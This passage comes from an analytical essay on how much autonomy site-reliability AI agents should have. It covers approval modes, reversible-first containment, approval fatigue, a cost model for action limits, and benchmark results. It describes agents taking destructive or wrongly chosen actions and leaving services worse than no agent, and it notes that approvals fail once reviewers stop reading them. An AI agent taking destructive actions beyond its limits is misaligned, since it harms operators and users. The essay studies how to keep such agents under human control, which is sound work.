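Only certain administrators can approve an action by Azure SRE Agent. Even in Autonomous mode, the agent must ask an administrator for authorization before it repairs anything if its account can only read data. At night, that could mean waking someone up. AWS's agent has to ask about every change, so a plan with five changes spends ten minutes waiting for approval if the operator needs two minutes for each. In another AWS design, a coding agent writes the repair as a proposed code change, which a developer reviews before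 the normal pipeline deploys it. That makes the repair easy to roll back, but customers have to wait for both the review and the deployment.

Harm can become irreversible during the wait. If the thief with the stolen key copies 1,000 customer records a minute, a 20-minute wait exposes 20,000 records that nobody can make secret again. Those 20 minutes would count as safe under a policy that covers only the agent's own actions.

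The agent should therefore contain the harm with a reversible action first, then ask about the permanent one. If it disables the key after one minute, the thief gets about 1,000 records, and someone can decide the next morning whether to delete the key. Some incidents have no reversible first step, and for those the company has to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers. Taking the service offline could be right during a data leak, but it would be a bad choice if the website is merely slow.

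### Saved copies, retries and unread approvals

How much storage undo needs depends on how much the agent saves. The forty old delivery charges fit in a few kilobytes. If an agent instead copied a 500 GB database before each of four attempts, it would need 2 TB of space and more than five hours at 100 MB a second. Saving only what the next command will change, as STRATUS does, takes much less space and time. But the agent then can't restore anything it changed by accident and hadn't saved.

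Undoing a failed repair and trying again also takes time. In the tests with GPT-4o, STRATUS took about ten minutes longer per problem than a simpler agent, although it solved more problems.

Approvals take up people's attention. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, ordinary tasks needed about 1.6 approvals each. A company with 50 such tasks a day would have to answer about 80 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

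Filters that block too much make this worse. A developer writing for DZone tested a commercial guardrail on 100 sample requests to an agent. When set to catch every dangerous request, the guardrail had a false positive rate of 40% and blocked requests that only listed resources. This was a small test of a general-purpose text filter, and a filter given the command the agent was about to run should do better.

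Microsoft advises teams to use Review mode for two to four weeks and then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of action they consistently approve. This is sensible for frequent actions such as restarts, but a short trial is unlikely to reveal a rare mistake. If an agent proposes something destructive in one incident out of 250, and the team has two incidents a day, there is an 80% chance that a four-week trial will include no such proposal. Consistent approval can also mean that people have stopped reading the requests.

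### When the limit pays for itself

A simple model can compare the limit with no limit. Let c be the share of incidents that reversible actions can end, and D the cost of handing one of the others to a person. Let u be the chance per incident that an unrestricted agent destroys something the limit would have protected, and L the resulting loss. An unrestricted agent then causes an expected loss of uL per incident, while the limit costs (1 − c)D. The limit pays for itself if

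uL > (1 − c)D.

Suppose c is 0.8, L is $10 million, and D is $200,000, which is 40 extra minutes of outage at $5,000 a minute. The limit then costs an average of 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 per incident, so the break-even value of u is $40,000 divided by $10 million, or 0.4%. The limit is worthwhile if an unrestricted agent would destroy something in more than one incident in 250.

D should include only the extra cost of the handover. If the unrestricted agent would fail in a third of the incidents that a limited agent hands over, a person would have to deal with that third anyway, so the average D falls to about $133,000 and the break-even to 0.27%.

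We can extend the example to the other policies. Suppose an approval takes ten minutes, which costs $50,000, and the person stops nine out of ten destructive actions. Suppose also that saving state first raises c to 0.9 and costs $1,000 per incident. The expected costs per incident are then as follows:

| Policy | u = 0.1% | u = 0.4% | u = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $10,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
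| Reversible actions only | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Approval for the rest | $11,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Saving state first | $21,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Saving state first, approval for the rest | $7,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 |

With these numbers, the combination in the last row is always cheapest, and the strictest policy is never a good choice. This depends on people reading the approval requests. If they stop only half of the destructive actions and u is 1%, the approval policy costs $60,000 per incident, and allowing only reversible actions would be cheaper.

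### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

The study of Microsoft Teams measured something close to c. Rolling back, restarting, adding capacity or moving traffic ended 44% of severe incidents. Including fixes to code or configuration, many of which are reversible, would bring the total to 65%. The example's value of 0.8 for c may therefore be too high. If c is 0.5, the break-even rises to 1%. However, these figures are based on repairs people made, and an agent might find reversible repairs where people used other methods.

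A company can estimate D from its own outages and its engineers' response times. L is known only for individual disasters, such as the $460 million that Knight Capital lost. It can also be much smaller than it first appears, as it was for PocketOS.

Nobody has measured u. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 systems that use language models for operations. Fourteen only assist people, six investigate without changing anything, and two can make changes within narrow limits. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of either of those two in production. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the evidence is fairly strong for reading data and diagnosing faults, but much less complete for making changes.

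To be 95% confident that u is below 0.4%, a company would need about 750 incidents in which the agent destroyed nothing, which would take just over a year at two incidents a day. The company can collect this data without running an unrestricted agent. Under the approval policy, it can count how often the agent asks to do something destructive, as long as an engineer later checks a sample of the approved requests as well.

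### Slow repairs with reversible tools

Agents may lose more time to slow and badly chosen repairs than to being limited to reversible actions. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues gave agents roughly the tools that a limited agent would have. The agents could restart a program, roll it back, change how many copies of it run, switch feature flags, edit settings and deploy patches, but they had no tool for deleting data.

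Each run introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. The agents had to diagnose the faults from a stream of alerts. They could act only in short sessions, one every two minutes, and most faults lasted between four and twelve minutes before the benchmark removed them. None of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, although one additional run reached 5.1%. The method that repaired 2.4% was a fixed script that used no language model and rolled back a service when its error rate or delays set off an alert.

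Two runs with the same type of fault, a wrong image name, show how much speed matters. In one, an agent called Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two changes to its settings and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It rolled the service back in minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault in minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

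The short windows make the agents look worse than they would in production, where a fault doesn't disappear after twelve minutes and a late repair is still useful. In separate runs with only five faults, all active until the end, a simple agent repaired half of them, compared with 18% in runs with ten faults. Tian and colleagues also used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 per run. Stronger models would probably do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mitigated more than three quarters of the incidents in SREGym, where it worked on one incident at a time and had up to 30 minutes.

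Besides speed, the choice of remedy was a problem. Most of the agents that acted directed more than half of their actions at a faulty service, but they usually applied the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, the simple agent took 46 actions in three runs, and 44 targeted faults that it never repaired. Permission to delete data would have made little difference, because the agents often already had the right remedy among their tools.

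Several agents also left users with more errors and delays than in a run without an agent, up to 50% more in the worst case. Some of this is probably chance, since each comparison used only one run without an agent. One method was 24% worse than doing nothing even though it took only five actions across three runs.

Reversible actions can still cause outages. One of the faults that Tian and colleagues introduced was scaling a service to zero running copies. An agent with a scaling tool could do the same by mistake. If nobody noticed for ten minutes, the outage would cost $50,000 at the rate in the example, more than the limit costs per incident on average. The company can prevent this by building a minimum number of copies into the tool.

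The simulated network in Vallabhaneni and colleagues' design is meant to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only DNS server. That action is reversible in principle, but the rollback script may need DNS, as many of Facebook's repair tools did in 2021.
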